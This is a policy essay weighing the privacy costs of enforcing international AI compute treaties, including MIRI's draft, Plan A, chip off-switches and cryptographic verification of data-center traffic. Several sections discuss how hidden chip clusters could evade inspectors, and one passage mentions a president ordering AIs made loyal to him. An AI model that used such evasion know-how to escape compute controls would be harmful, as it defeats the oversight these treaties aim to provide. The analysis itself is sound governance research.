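Arms inspectors have mostly visited missile bases and chemical plants, which few members of the public deal with. But people send data centers questions about their health, work and politics. How much a government would learn about its citizens depends on what its inspectors have to check.

### What inspectors would learn

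A register of chips shows a government which companies own them, where they keep them and how many they have. Checking a training run reveals the developer's code and data but little about the public, unless the developer trains on its users' conversations. Checking inference can reveal almost everything people do with AI, because the traffic consists of their questions and the model's answers. Tracking researchers affects far fewer people but monitors them individually.

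Three of the plans would expose these things to very different degrees:

| | MIRI's draft | Aguirre | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Chip locations, from timed signals | About 98.5% of existing chips |
| What a training run does | Code, data and partly trained models, for runs above 10²² FLOP | The amount of computation | Nearly everything, because companies publish it |
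| What users ask | Little, unless inspectors rerun samples of the work | Nothing | Potentially most of it |
| Whom researchers work for | Interviews and employment tracking | No tracking | No tracking |

Inspectors under MIRI's draft could mostly ignore users, because the draft assumes that existing models are safe to run. They would only need to know that a cluster wasn't secretly training a new one. Slowing the connections between chips would largely rule that out without anyone reading users' messages. Rerunning a sample of the cluster's work would be more intrusive, because inspectors would need the inputs, which may include customers' questions.

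Those checks would not be enough once a lawful model could do AI research, because monitors would have to read requests to see whether somebody was asking for a better training method. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would require "more invasive measures", and they cite this as a reason to stop early. Plan A would let AI reach the level of the best human experts, so it would have this problem throughout the 2030s.

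### The July 2026 critique of Plan A

According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would let governments read AI traffic as plain text through optical taps, devices that copy the light signals passing through a fiber cable. In the scenario, nearly the whole economy runs on AI, so the taps would copy the AI traffic of people starting a business, engineers designing a product and candidates planning an election campaign. The critique compares this to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer.

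The plan does contain a privacy rule called zero data retention, under which an AI company doesn't store its customers' questions or the answers. But the critic points out that the plan limits how many chips may offer this service. The limits apply to the whole world, and Kokotajlo did not dispute them when he replied to the critique:

| Promise to the user | Limit (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total | Chip time per person per day |
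|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 1 second |
| No records, with some probability | 100 million | 0.1% | 18 minutes |
| No promise | 100 billion | 99.9% | 12 chips, all day |

The last two columns assume that companies use each allowance in full. The final column divides the chips equally among 8 billion people. The fully private allowance is less than a tenth of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data center.

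The probabilistic promise presumably means that companies would keep a random sample of conversations. That protects an occasional user much better than a regular one. If a company kept 1% of messages, somebody who sent 100 of them would face this chance of having at least one on file:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The middle allowance would be generous today, since the world had only about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that total doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in under three years, and from then on a growing share of AI use would not be covered by any promise.

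The critic's other complaint is that nobody would enforce the privacy rule. If China expelled the American auditors, the United States could destroy its new chips. But if China kept records of its own citizens' conversations, Washington would have little reason to respond, and Beijing would have little reason to respond if the United States did the same. The critic expects governments to drop the rule, because the rest of the plan would work without it. Another participant in the discussion asked why China would sign a version of Plan A with the privacy rule when it could ask for one without it.

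The monitoring seems to deserve more weight than the size of the allowances, which negotiators could easily raise. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that data centers serving customers would stay private, in contrast to research centers. But it is much easier to keep a conversation from the public than from a government that has a tap on the cable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes checks that would give inspectors only cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic while the operator kept the readable version, and engineers are working on such checks.

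### Whether the alternatives are more private

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse on every other path his team had considered, except a complete shutdown. Instead of Plan A, the United States could try to sabotage Chinese AI, use its lead to do safety research, or race. He argued that in each case fewer companies in fewer countries would have the best AI, and the public would know much less about how they trained it. He added that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more service that keeps no records. He accepted that governments might start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but thought the same was true of every rival plan.

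Another commenter doubted that much would change. In theory the American government can already read conversations with commercial models, and with open models that run on rented servers, so the plan would only take away models that people run on their own machines. A reply argued that the government can make a company hand over recorded conversations if officials have good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but that officials who want to snoop without a reason have to lie to the company. A tap would remove the company from the process, along with its lawyers and its own records of what officials requested.

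AI companies already monitor their users considerably. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how OpenAI banned the account of a ChatGPT user who had written about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to warn the police, but the company decided not to. Months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Canada. Officials in Ottawa then summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when to report such users. Alexander points out that AI services that keep no records would end this kind of monitoring, though on the critic's figures only for a tiny part of AI use.

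Alexander defends the plan mainly by discussing its chip rules. Factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, which he thinks would put AI chips at about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulation without affecting most people. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules that already required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and physical security, and almost nobody called them tyrannical. He is right that registering chips doesn't create a surveillance state. But the critic objects to reading the traffic, and Alexander's list of the plan's chip regulations doesn't mention the taps that would be used to do it.

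Competition might protect some users. One commenter expected European governments to want AI for handling their own secrets, and to audit one another's providers so that none could spy on the rest. Companies with equally good models might also compete mainly on privacy. The critic doubted that Europe would offer foreigners the service it built for its officials, and had more faith in small startups than in any of the three big jurisdictions.

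### Losing the private option

A person who distrusts every provider can download an open-weight model today and run it without telling anyone. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but denies that it involves surveillance, because nobody would search computers for old models and companies would have stopped making new ones.

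He also thinks open-weight models may disappear anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion might not give its model away. Governments may also restrict them, because a developer can't add safeguards to a model that people have already downloaded. The critic agrees that open models probably won't survive that long, but sees no reason to stop defending them.

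Few people run models at home, but the critic still wants to protect the option to run AI privately, partly because medium-sized companies can run open models on servers they control. The critic also compares private AI to encryption. If a reasonable share of people use strong encryption, officials can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later becomes a target can switch to it. Private AI would need enough ordinary users to give the same protection.

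MIRI's draft does better than Plan A on this point. People could keep using every open model that existed when the halt began, and those models would not fall far behind, because nobody could lawfully train a much stronger one. Under Plan A, an old open model would soon be useless for competing with a business or political campaign that used the latest AI.

Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban but skip the parts that spread power, such as the duty to publish research. That seems likely enough to matter, because security agencies would lobby for the ban, while the publication rule would cost the companies money and mostly help their rivals.

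### What governments could do with the data

Reading millions of conversations used to take so many clerks that most people were protected from most governments. AI removes that limit. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) cites research in which language models identified anonymous writers on a large scale. It also warns that governments avoid legal restrictions by buying commercially available data. It presents governments watching their own residents as a greater concern than companies or foreign states doing so, because no one else has the same power over those residents.

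The issue became public in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance of American citizens. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites reporting in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted to analyze data that could include people's movements, card payments and Google searches. Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon wanted its product, but a company's refusal would matter much less if officials could get the data by tapping a cable.

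A cap also affects how good the government's own AI tools become. MIRI's halt would freeze them at about the level of existing models, which can already do a great deal. Plan A would let them improve for another decade. In its scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters make politicians use them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that leaders could easily use lie detectors to find and remove potential whistleblowers instead. He still prefers to allow the detectors, because a ban might mean that only the military has them, in secret.

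Under Plan A, most people would also live on a payment from the state. Kokotajlo thinks this citizens' dividend would spread economic power, since citizens who no longer work would otherwise have little influence over their governments. The dividend would spread power only if no official could stop an individual's payments. A government that could read critics' conversations and cut off their income would have more control over people than most dictatorships have had.

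### Researchers under MIRI's draft

Under MIRI's draft, governments would monitor AI researchers through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research the draft would restrict. Scher and colleagues want the monitoring to be non-invasive, which is plausible for interviews but much less so for intelligence gathering.

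Tens of thousands of people is a small number for a worldwide regime, but they are the people best able to tell the public whether the government is exaggerating a danger or hiding a project of its own. A researcher whose career depends on complying with the rules may prefer to keep quiet.

Some people would have more to fear than others. Washington and Beijing would both receive everything the treaty's technical body learned, so Beijing could keep track of where Chinese researchers worked even after they had emigrated to escape the Communist Party.

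MIRI responds to the charge of authoritarianism partly by arguing that governments already have such powers. Scher and colleagues note that the American government carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries could limit abuse.

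The precedents show that a democracy can live with such powers, but they don't fit AI research very well. Most people who work on nuclear weapons accepted secrecy when they took the job. AI researchers have published freely for decades, many of them at universities, and the draft would restrict what they may teach as well as build. American courts have also never fully settled how far nuclear secrecy can limit speech. In 1979 the government won an order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case when a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

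Citing existing surveillance is the weakest part of the reply, because many of the treaty's critics object to that surveillance too.

### Would a deal strengthen the Chinese party-state?

China lacks the independent regulators that *A Narrow Path* calls for. Its agencies answer to a government that the Communist Party controls, and they can be very strict when the leadership wants them to be. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized them in public. The same agencies would find it hard to act against a laboratory that the leadership favored.

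Local officials are another obstacle, because their careers have depended on economic growth. During China's campaign against air pollution, some of them protected local factories by underreporting emissions, until Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed them. Officials who were proud of their province's AI company might shield it in the same way. Beijing would probably send its own inspectors again, so a treaty strict enough to satisfy Washington would tighten the Party's hold on companies and provinces.

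Foreign inspectors could make up for some of a domestic regulator's lack of independence. China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to some of its civilian nuclear plants. American auditors could likewise catch a forbidden training run that a Chinese regulator had overlooked. But their job would not include checking whether the police were reading people's messages, and they might hesitate to raise it if doing so put the deal at risk.

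In Plan A's scenario, the public in both countries can see what regulators are doing and why. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, asked whether its writers knew how the Chinese state works. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains why Beijing might want a deal but doesn't address his question. Friedman thinks the Chinese Communist Party might reject such openness even if it fully understood the dangers of AI, because it might prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI under a deal that exposes its research and limits its discretion.

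If Beijing did sign, surveillance might change less there than in a democracy. Chinese law already requires companies to assist state intelligence work and online services to verify their users' identities. Chinese citizens would mainly lose open-weight models, most of which come from Chinese companies. They might gain something from the publication of training methods, because foreign experts could then spot an AI trained to favor the Party. Censors could still keep that finding from spreading within China.

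### An American president and the laboratories

Krier objects more broadly that Plan A treats companies as the main danger and gives governments the tools for repression. He argues that states committed the great atrocities of the past far more often than businesses did, and that the plan's checks would catch a country cheating on the deal but wouldn't stop it from abusing its own people. The AI Futures Project responds that the president already has these powers. Officials can see inside data centers, a president could commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, and export controls can cut off its revenue. The taps would let the public and other governments see what Washington can already see.

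This response is half right. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly export controls can shut down a model. But the Defense Production Act of 1950 is less sweeping than the response suggests. It lets a president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which is much less power than taking the companies over. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. The public would also see only the research, so the taps would not reveal whose conversations the government was reading.

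Ramez Naam, another critic, argues that the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that its writers mean to prevent authoritarianism. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the United States already violates that spirit more seriously, and for worse reasons, without being an authoritarian state. It is unclear how the Supreme Court would treat conversations with an AI. American courts have traditionally given less protection to records that people hand to a company, but in 2018 the Court required a warrant for most location records from mobile phones.

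Besides Congress and the courts, Friedman lists other limits on a president. Federal agencies have overlapping powers, states influence where companies build and get electricity, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. He thinks Plan A gives America one of China's strengths, command over industry, and gives China one of America's, openness to auditors.

These limits would be strongest before the plan began, because a president would need new laws and a great deal of money to build the inspection system. They would be weaker once it was running, because officials could read traffic or switch off chips in minutes, while a lawsuit takes months and the people under surveillance might never learn that they had grounds to sue. One of Plan A's appendices suggests that courts could step in when a regulator did its job badly. Krier says this reinvents judicial review, which American courts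 have exercised for two centuries.

A president might also take over the laboratories, which would undo the plan's separation between the state that regulates AI and the companies that build it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a takeover would be the simplest promise for a candidate to make in an election about AI, since so many voters dislike the companies. The reader also doubted that any government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. The scenario doesn't explore this possibility.

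Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people should pay more attention to the differences between kinds of off-switch. As he describes it, Plan A would let a handful of governments halt all computing, including their own. He considers that much less dangerous than a switch that lets its owner disable chosen opponents and keep computing. A president would gain little at home from shutting down the whole economy. Critics worry more about the taps used to monitor data centers, because those could be aimed at one person.

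Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that publishing research would help expose a president who secretly ordered developers to make AIs loyal to him in a constitutional crisis, but would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. He thinks the danger is greater than with nuclear weapons because they are of little use against domestic opponents, while a superintelligence would help its owner win any kind of political struggle.

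## Would enforcement have to tighten as algorithms improve?

The number of people a cap would bring under watch depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, and that amount keeps falling. Researchers find better training methods and prepare better data, so a legal limit in FLOP permits more capable AI every year unless somebody lowers it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores far higher on a standard test of knowledge.

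Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If the requirement has to fall by a factor *R* and falls by a factor *g* each year, the time this takes is:

years = ln *R* / ln *g*

MIRI's draft would allow training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP and require reports only for those of at least 10²² FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). A single H100 could then train it in 117 days.

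The minimum cluster size that inspectors have to monitor falls at the same rate. If the right uninspected limit is 16 H100-equivalents now, it would be one H100-equivalent in about 2.5 years (ln 16 / ln 3). Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Secretly training a frontier model on ordinary phones and computers is still some way off. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, which no government could arrange in secret. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that share would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, to about one device in a thousand.

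### Estimates from twofold to sixtyfold

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the first stage of training. The study's lead author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, now guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year when later stages are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

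MIRI has also revised its view. A month after the draft treaty, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it tracked the least computation any model had used to reach that level and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

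Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of three- to fourfold, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The spread is so wide because the calculation depends heavily on a quantity that researchers can barely measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single ability score and modelled it like this:

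score = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The paper finds that *b* rises by 0.297 a year at the frontier and estimates *k* at 0.168. The score therefore stays constant if ln(training FLOP) falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means training FLOP falls by a factor of about 6. But the estimate of *k* rests on only three model families, all made by Meta. One family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall and another gives a twentyfold fall.

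The same model implies that if research continued under a fixed limit on training compute, AI would still improve at a little over half its recent speed. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 a year, and better software accounted for roughly 0.3 of that.

That may overstate the danger from small clusters, because many improvements help only in big training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a decade of new methods made training about 8 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and perhaps 20 times at 10¹⁶, against a usual estimate of 22,000 times for the largest runs. When extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, in the middle of the range that MIRI would monitor, the results imply that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls 2.23-fold a year. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

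These rates give very different amounts of time. The last two rows assume rates that a research ban might achieve, which nobody has measured:

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Basis | 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² | 16 chips become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
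| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's later expectation | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | Assumed, weak ban | 11 years | 7 years |
| 1.2-fold | Assumed, strong ban | 25 years | 15 years |

By MIRI's later figure, the 16-chip threshold would be out of date within a year if research continued as before. The cases for restricting research and for doubting that a cap could last are therefore both stronger than the draft treaty suggests.

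### Restricting research

MIRI's draft would ban research that reduces the computation needed for training. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden drops as well as the steady yearly decline. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. With steady progress, governments would have warning that the limits were failing, but a discovery like that might come without any. Scher and colleagues also worry that a very different way of building AI might need so little hardware that counting chips would be useless.

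Under a strong ban, it might be 15 years before a single chip mattered. That delay would be fragile, because if algorithms improved 1.2-fold a year, one discovery as big as the transformer would shorten it by 11 years.

The enforcers would have authority over research, but if the ban worked, they could leave almost everybody else alone because they would have no reason to inspect small computers. MIRI is in effect choosing to watch tens of thousands of researchers so that governments need not watch hundreds of millions of computer owners. Someone who cares mostly about mass surveillance could reasonably prefer that, even though it is hard on the researchers.

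The ban would also make secret research more valuable. If a government kept improving its algorithms threefold a year while everyone else's stayed the same, after five years its methods would be 243 times as efficient as theirs, and 16 of its chips could do the work of nearly 4,000 elsewhere. Governments with large classified laboratories, including both of the treaty's founders, are best placed to do this.

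### Setting a deadline

Under Plan A, the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI would still fall, but more slowly, and the plan is meant to finish before it falls far enough to matter. According to Astral Codex Ten, once a university's computers can train such an AI, rivals can no longer make a deal without trusting each other, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3¹¹, or about 177,000, over the 11 years between the scenario's deal and superintelligence. A model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train in 2029 would take less than 10²² in 2040, and 16 H100s could train it in four days. So the deadline is far too late unless regulators also slow algorithmic progress substantially. The model would still need 1,000 H100s running for a year in 2040 only if the requirement fell no faster than about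 1.4-fold a year. One critic of Plan A thought its regulators could halve the speed of progress at best. The requirement would then fall about 1.7-fold a year, and 1,000 H100s could train the model in a month in 2040.

Under Plan A, unlike under a fixed cap, everyone would have lawful AIs much better than the 2029 model by the late 2030s, and could use them for defense. This would reduce the need for tighter enforcement but not remove it. Somebody who secretly trained the 2029 model would be dangerous mainly if the model could do harm that is hard to defend against, such as designing a pathogen.

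The enforcers would oversee a growing stock of chips, though they would not have to search ever smaller computers. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) reports an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect them to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. The regulators would also need the discretion to stop a new technique that companies in several countries wanted, which would give them some of the power over research that they would have under MIRI's ban.

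### Limiting the supply of chips

A third approach would allow research but limit the number of chips. One participant in the debate over Plan A calls this Plan A\* and thinks that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a version would resolve Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce than its own plan.

The approach relies on algorithmic progress itself needing chips. Researchers have to test their ideas, and many that look good in a small test fail in a large one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this by assuming that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its future compute, which grow more slowly than in the past, it forecasts that AIs able to reliably do a month-long software task would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued.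 The paper describes its experimental evidence for the assumption as limited. If new ideas can come from thought alone, or from better data, scarce chips would delay them much less.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. If it could, Plan A\* would fail at the worst time. Davidson accepts that some algorithms help more at larger scales, but doubts that this slows the companies much. He argues that the companies probably measure their progress every few months, so their figures already leave out most of the effect.

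Limiting chips would intrude least on private life. Inspectors would watch a handful of factories, and nobody would need permission to publish a paper. But whoever controlled the factories would also decide who got the few new chips. Researchers in Brazil, for example, could study AI freely but would have very little hardware to run it on. The five companies that already own most of the world's compute would keep their advantage unless governments took some of it away.

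*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a follow-up to Plan A, proposes a milder measure that companies could adopt sooner. Each AI company would disclose how it divides its chips among customers, safety work and research into stronger AI, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting that research to 15% of each company's chips from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An auditor who checks percentages has much less power than an inspector who approves training runs. A year is short, though, and Larsen and Dean want governments to use it to set up Plan A or a full shutdown.

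### The chips that inspectors miss

All three approaches have to cope with hidden chips. Plan A's deadline assumes that anyone using the 1.5% of chips its inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. The project is slow because it has about one chip for every 200 that the lawful researchers use.

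That reasoning depends on everyone else continuing to advance. If 500,000 hidden chips could work as one system, they would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three weeks. A run of that size would be unremarkable under Plan A as long as the shared ceiling kept rising. Under MIRI's draft, it would be a thousand times the legal limit, and the cheat would have the strongest AI in the world by a wide margin. Plan A faces a similar danger during its pause, when lawful developers stop once their AI matches top experts but a secret developer could continue.

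Limiting the supply of chips also makes hidden ones a larger share of the total. The same 500,000 hidden chips would be 0.25% of 200 million but 3% of the 16 million that existed at the end of 2025. Kokotajlo has raised this objection to proposals to dismantle the chip factories. He imagines that in 2040 negotiations over restarting AI are dragging on while a secret project has improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. His critic replied that spies would probably discover the project and that governments serious enough to destroy their own factories would bomb it.

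The 1.5% estimate is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project calls its model of covert projects a current best guess and asks for more research on them. Smuggled chips alone may exceed 1.5% of the world's total. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 4% of that total at the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to find nearly two-thirds of those, plus all the chips that weren't smuggled, to leave only 1.5% undetected.

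If the United States and China hid the same share of their chips, the United States would gain, because it has about nine times as many. China would have to hide 13.5% of its chips to match 1.5% of America's. It might be able to hide that much larger a share, because American companies publicize their data centers, journalists visit them, and employees can talk to the press with less fear than Chinese employees can. Smaller states would lose in either case, because they have few chips to hide and no satellites to find anyone else's.

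An error in the other direction would help the enforcers. If inspectors had found everything but believed 5% was missing, they would have a continuing reason for more searches, wider monitoring and harsher penalties. Nobody could easily prove them wrong, because a search that finds no hidden chips looks the same whether or not any exist.

### Can any level avoid both problems?

Each year, as algorithms improve, a smaller hidden cluster could train a dangerous model, so leaving the limits alone would make cheating easier. If governments kept lowering the limits, they would have to inspect more universities, then small companies, and eventually households, which would give the police more power than most supporters of a cap want.

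A limit can avoid both problems for as long as dangerous training needs many more chips than anyone could hide. Suppose that danger begins today at 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's proposed cap, and that a cheat is willing to compute for a year. An H100 at half speed does about 3 × 10²² operations in that time. The table gives the number of years before a hidden cluster of each size could train such a model:

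| Largest cluster that could stay hidden | Tenfold yearly fall | Threefold | 1.2-fold, under a strong research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19 |
| 100 H100s | 2.5 | 5.2 | 32 |

Since Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find 1,000 chips, the middle row is a fair guess. Governments would then have one and a half to three years before they had to look for smaller clusters, or about two decades if they also restricted research. If danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP instead, 1,000 hidden chips could reach it in four months today, and no level would avoid both problems even now. Nobody knows which assumption about where danger begins is closer to the truth.

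A lower legal ceiling doesn't lengthen these periods, because it doesn't change what a hidden cluster can do. It keeps lawful models weaker, which matters if somebody steals one, but it also gives cheaters a bigger advantage. A year of secret work on 1,000 H100s would produce a model trained with 32 times the computation MIRI's ceiling allows, but only 3% of what Aguirre would allow everybody.

The enforcers would also have to recognize when the limits needed tightening. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scores of model ability could reveal a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In simulations they usually detected it within two or three months, but they also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. An agency that lowered its limits at every alarm would often extend inspections for no reason, but waiting to be sure might mean acting too late. A research ban would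 make detection harder, because the scores come from comparing new models and developers would release far fewer of them, and a government's secret improvements would not show up in the scores.

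## Can treaty design limit the enforcers' power?

A treaty can restrain its enforcers with rules, which work only if someone punishes violations, or with hardware that makes some abuses impossible. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, made the proposal that relies most on hardware. He thought critics of Plan A should distinguish between kinds of off-switch.

### A switch that stops everyone

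In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI began to look catastrophically dangerous. Manufacturers would build a secure component into every industrial AI chip. To keep running, the chips would need new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, so any of the three could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

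Because the signatures would not refer to any particular chip, the same set would renew chips in Texas and Inner Mongolia. A body that wanted to cripple China's AI industry by withholding signatures would have to cripple America's as well. Aguirre's governor, by contrast, would license each chip separately and could turn down an unpopular customer.

The design also makes military exemptions harder. Buterin thinks a military would be the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules. If a law required data centers to shut down, officials could add exceptions one at a time. With shared signatures, an army would need chips made without the lock to avoid a shutdown, and random inspections might find them. The signing bodies would learn nothing about what anyone was computing, so they couldn't use the switch for surveillance.

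Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers. Buterin wanted governments to prepare a pause button for an emergency instead of slowing AI immediately, and to treat huge data centers differently from small ones (Asianet News, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, 2025).

The soft pause leaves several problems open. Any of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by doing nothing. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a given week, because of a political quarrel, a hack or a technical fault:

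Chance of a stoppage within a year = 1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 0.02%. But two bodies could then keep the chips running after the third had spotted a real danger. Buterin's version errs toward stopping the chips, which is sensible for an emergency brake. It also lets each body threaten to stop them in disputes unrelated to AI. As with mutually assured compute destruction, the economy that relied least on AI would have the least to fear from this threat.

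The lock would also apply only to new chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's raw AI compute is growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, if no old chips were retired, locked chips would make up 90% of the total after about 2.4 years (ln 10 / ln 2.6) and 99% after nearly five. If the bodies stopped signing before then, most of the chips still running would be American-owned, since the United States owns about nine times as many as China.

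Beijing would also have to trust the lock. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, advises each country to distrust any digital chip it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. If an American manufacturer hid an extra command in the lock that worked only on chips sold to China, the all-or-nothing switch could be used against China alone, and Beijing might not find out until that happened.

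Buterin admits that the scheme has "holes" and calls it a stopgap. He expects laptops to match the supercomputers of five years earlier, so the pause would only buy time to improve defenses such as cybersecurity and vaccines. He would try legal liability for AI harms first.

### Many hands on the switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes far more centralization than Buterin would accept. An international organization would gather most frontier compute into a few secure sites and develop advanced AI there. It would be modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbors under a common authority in 1952. The organization would have a powerful executive, which a parliament could dismiss. It could use its most advanced AIs only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defenses.

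Member states would keep separate means of stopping the organization. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could trigger remote off-switches. In extreme cases, a state with the necessary weapons could bomb the data centers, which the organization would build far from cities for that reason.

The low voting threshold addresses a weakness of MIRI's draft, in which the United States and China could agree to exempt their own projects. Under the multi-sovereign plan, they could shield a dangerous project only if more than 70% of the members went along with it. The same threshold could let a bloc coerce everyone else. If 90 states joined with one vote each, the 27 members of the European Union would have exactly 30% of the votes and could shut down the world's frontier AI over a trade dispute.

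Two other features would give the organization more power over its members than Buterin's signatures would give anyone. First, it could punish a state selectively by withdrawing the best models, then all advanced models, and finally ordinary computing capacity, although harsher penalties would need more votes. Second, it would monitor every interaction between its AIs and the outside world. Although a state could ensure that the organization stopped computing, citizens would have no other source of advanced AI.

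The states' switches would also have to withstand tampering by an organization with the best AIs in the world. If it secretly disabled them, the remaining check would be military, and few members could use it. Portugal, for example, would depend on France or the United States to bomb the site.

Bringing the plan about raises another problem. Its author wants Britain and France to warn other powers, including allies, that they might respond to uncontrolled AI projects with escalating measures, up to conventional missile strikes on data centers. The author hopes these warnings would push Washington and Beijing to cooperate, but is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

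### Checking without reading

Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a computation followed a rule without revealing the data. Lawfare explains the principle: one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. Cankaya's working paper applies this to a data center in four steps:

1. Inspectors attach taps to the data center's cables. Each tap computes a "hash" of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and that nobody can turn back into the data.
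2. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the readable records.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator loads the matching records into a sealed computer system with no outside connection.
4. That system checks that the records match their fingerprints, reruns the work and gives an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand, such as "approved model, no training".

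*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Someone could still run a forbidden job inside, but would struggle to get the results out unnoticed.

Inspectors would need only a small sample. If they recheck a fraction *f* of all jobs and a cheat runs *n* forbidden ones, the chance of missing them all is:

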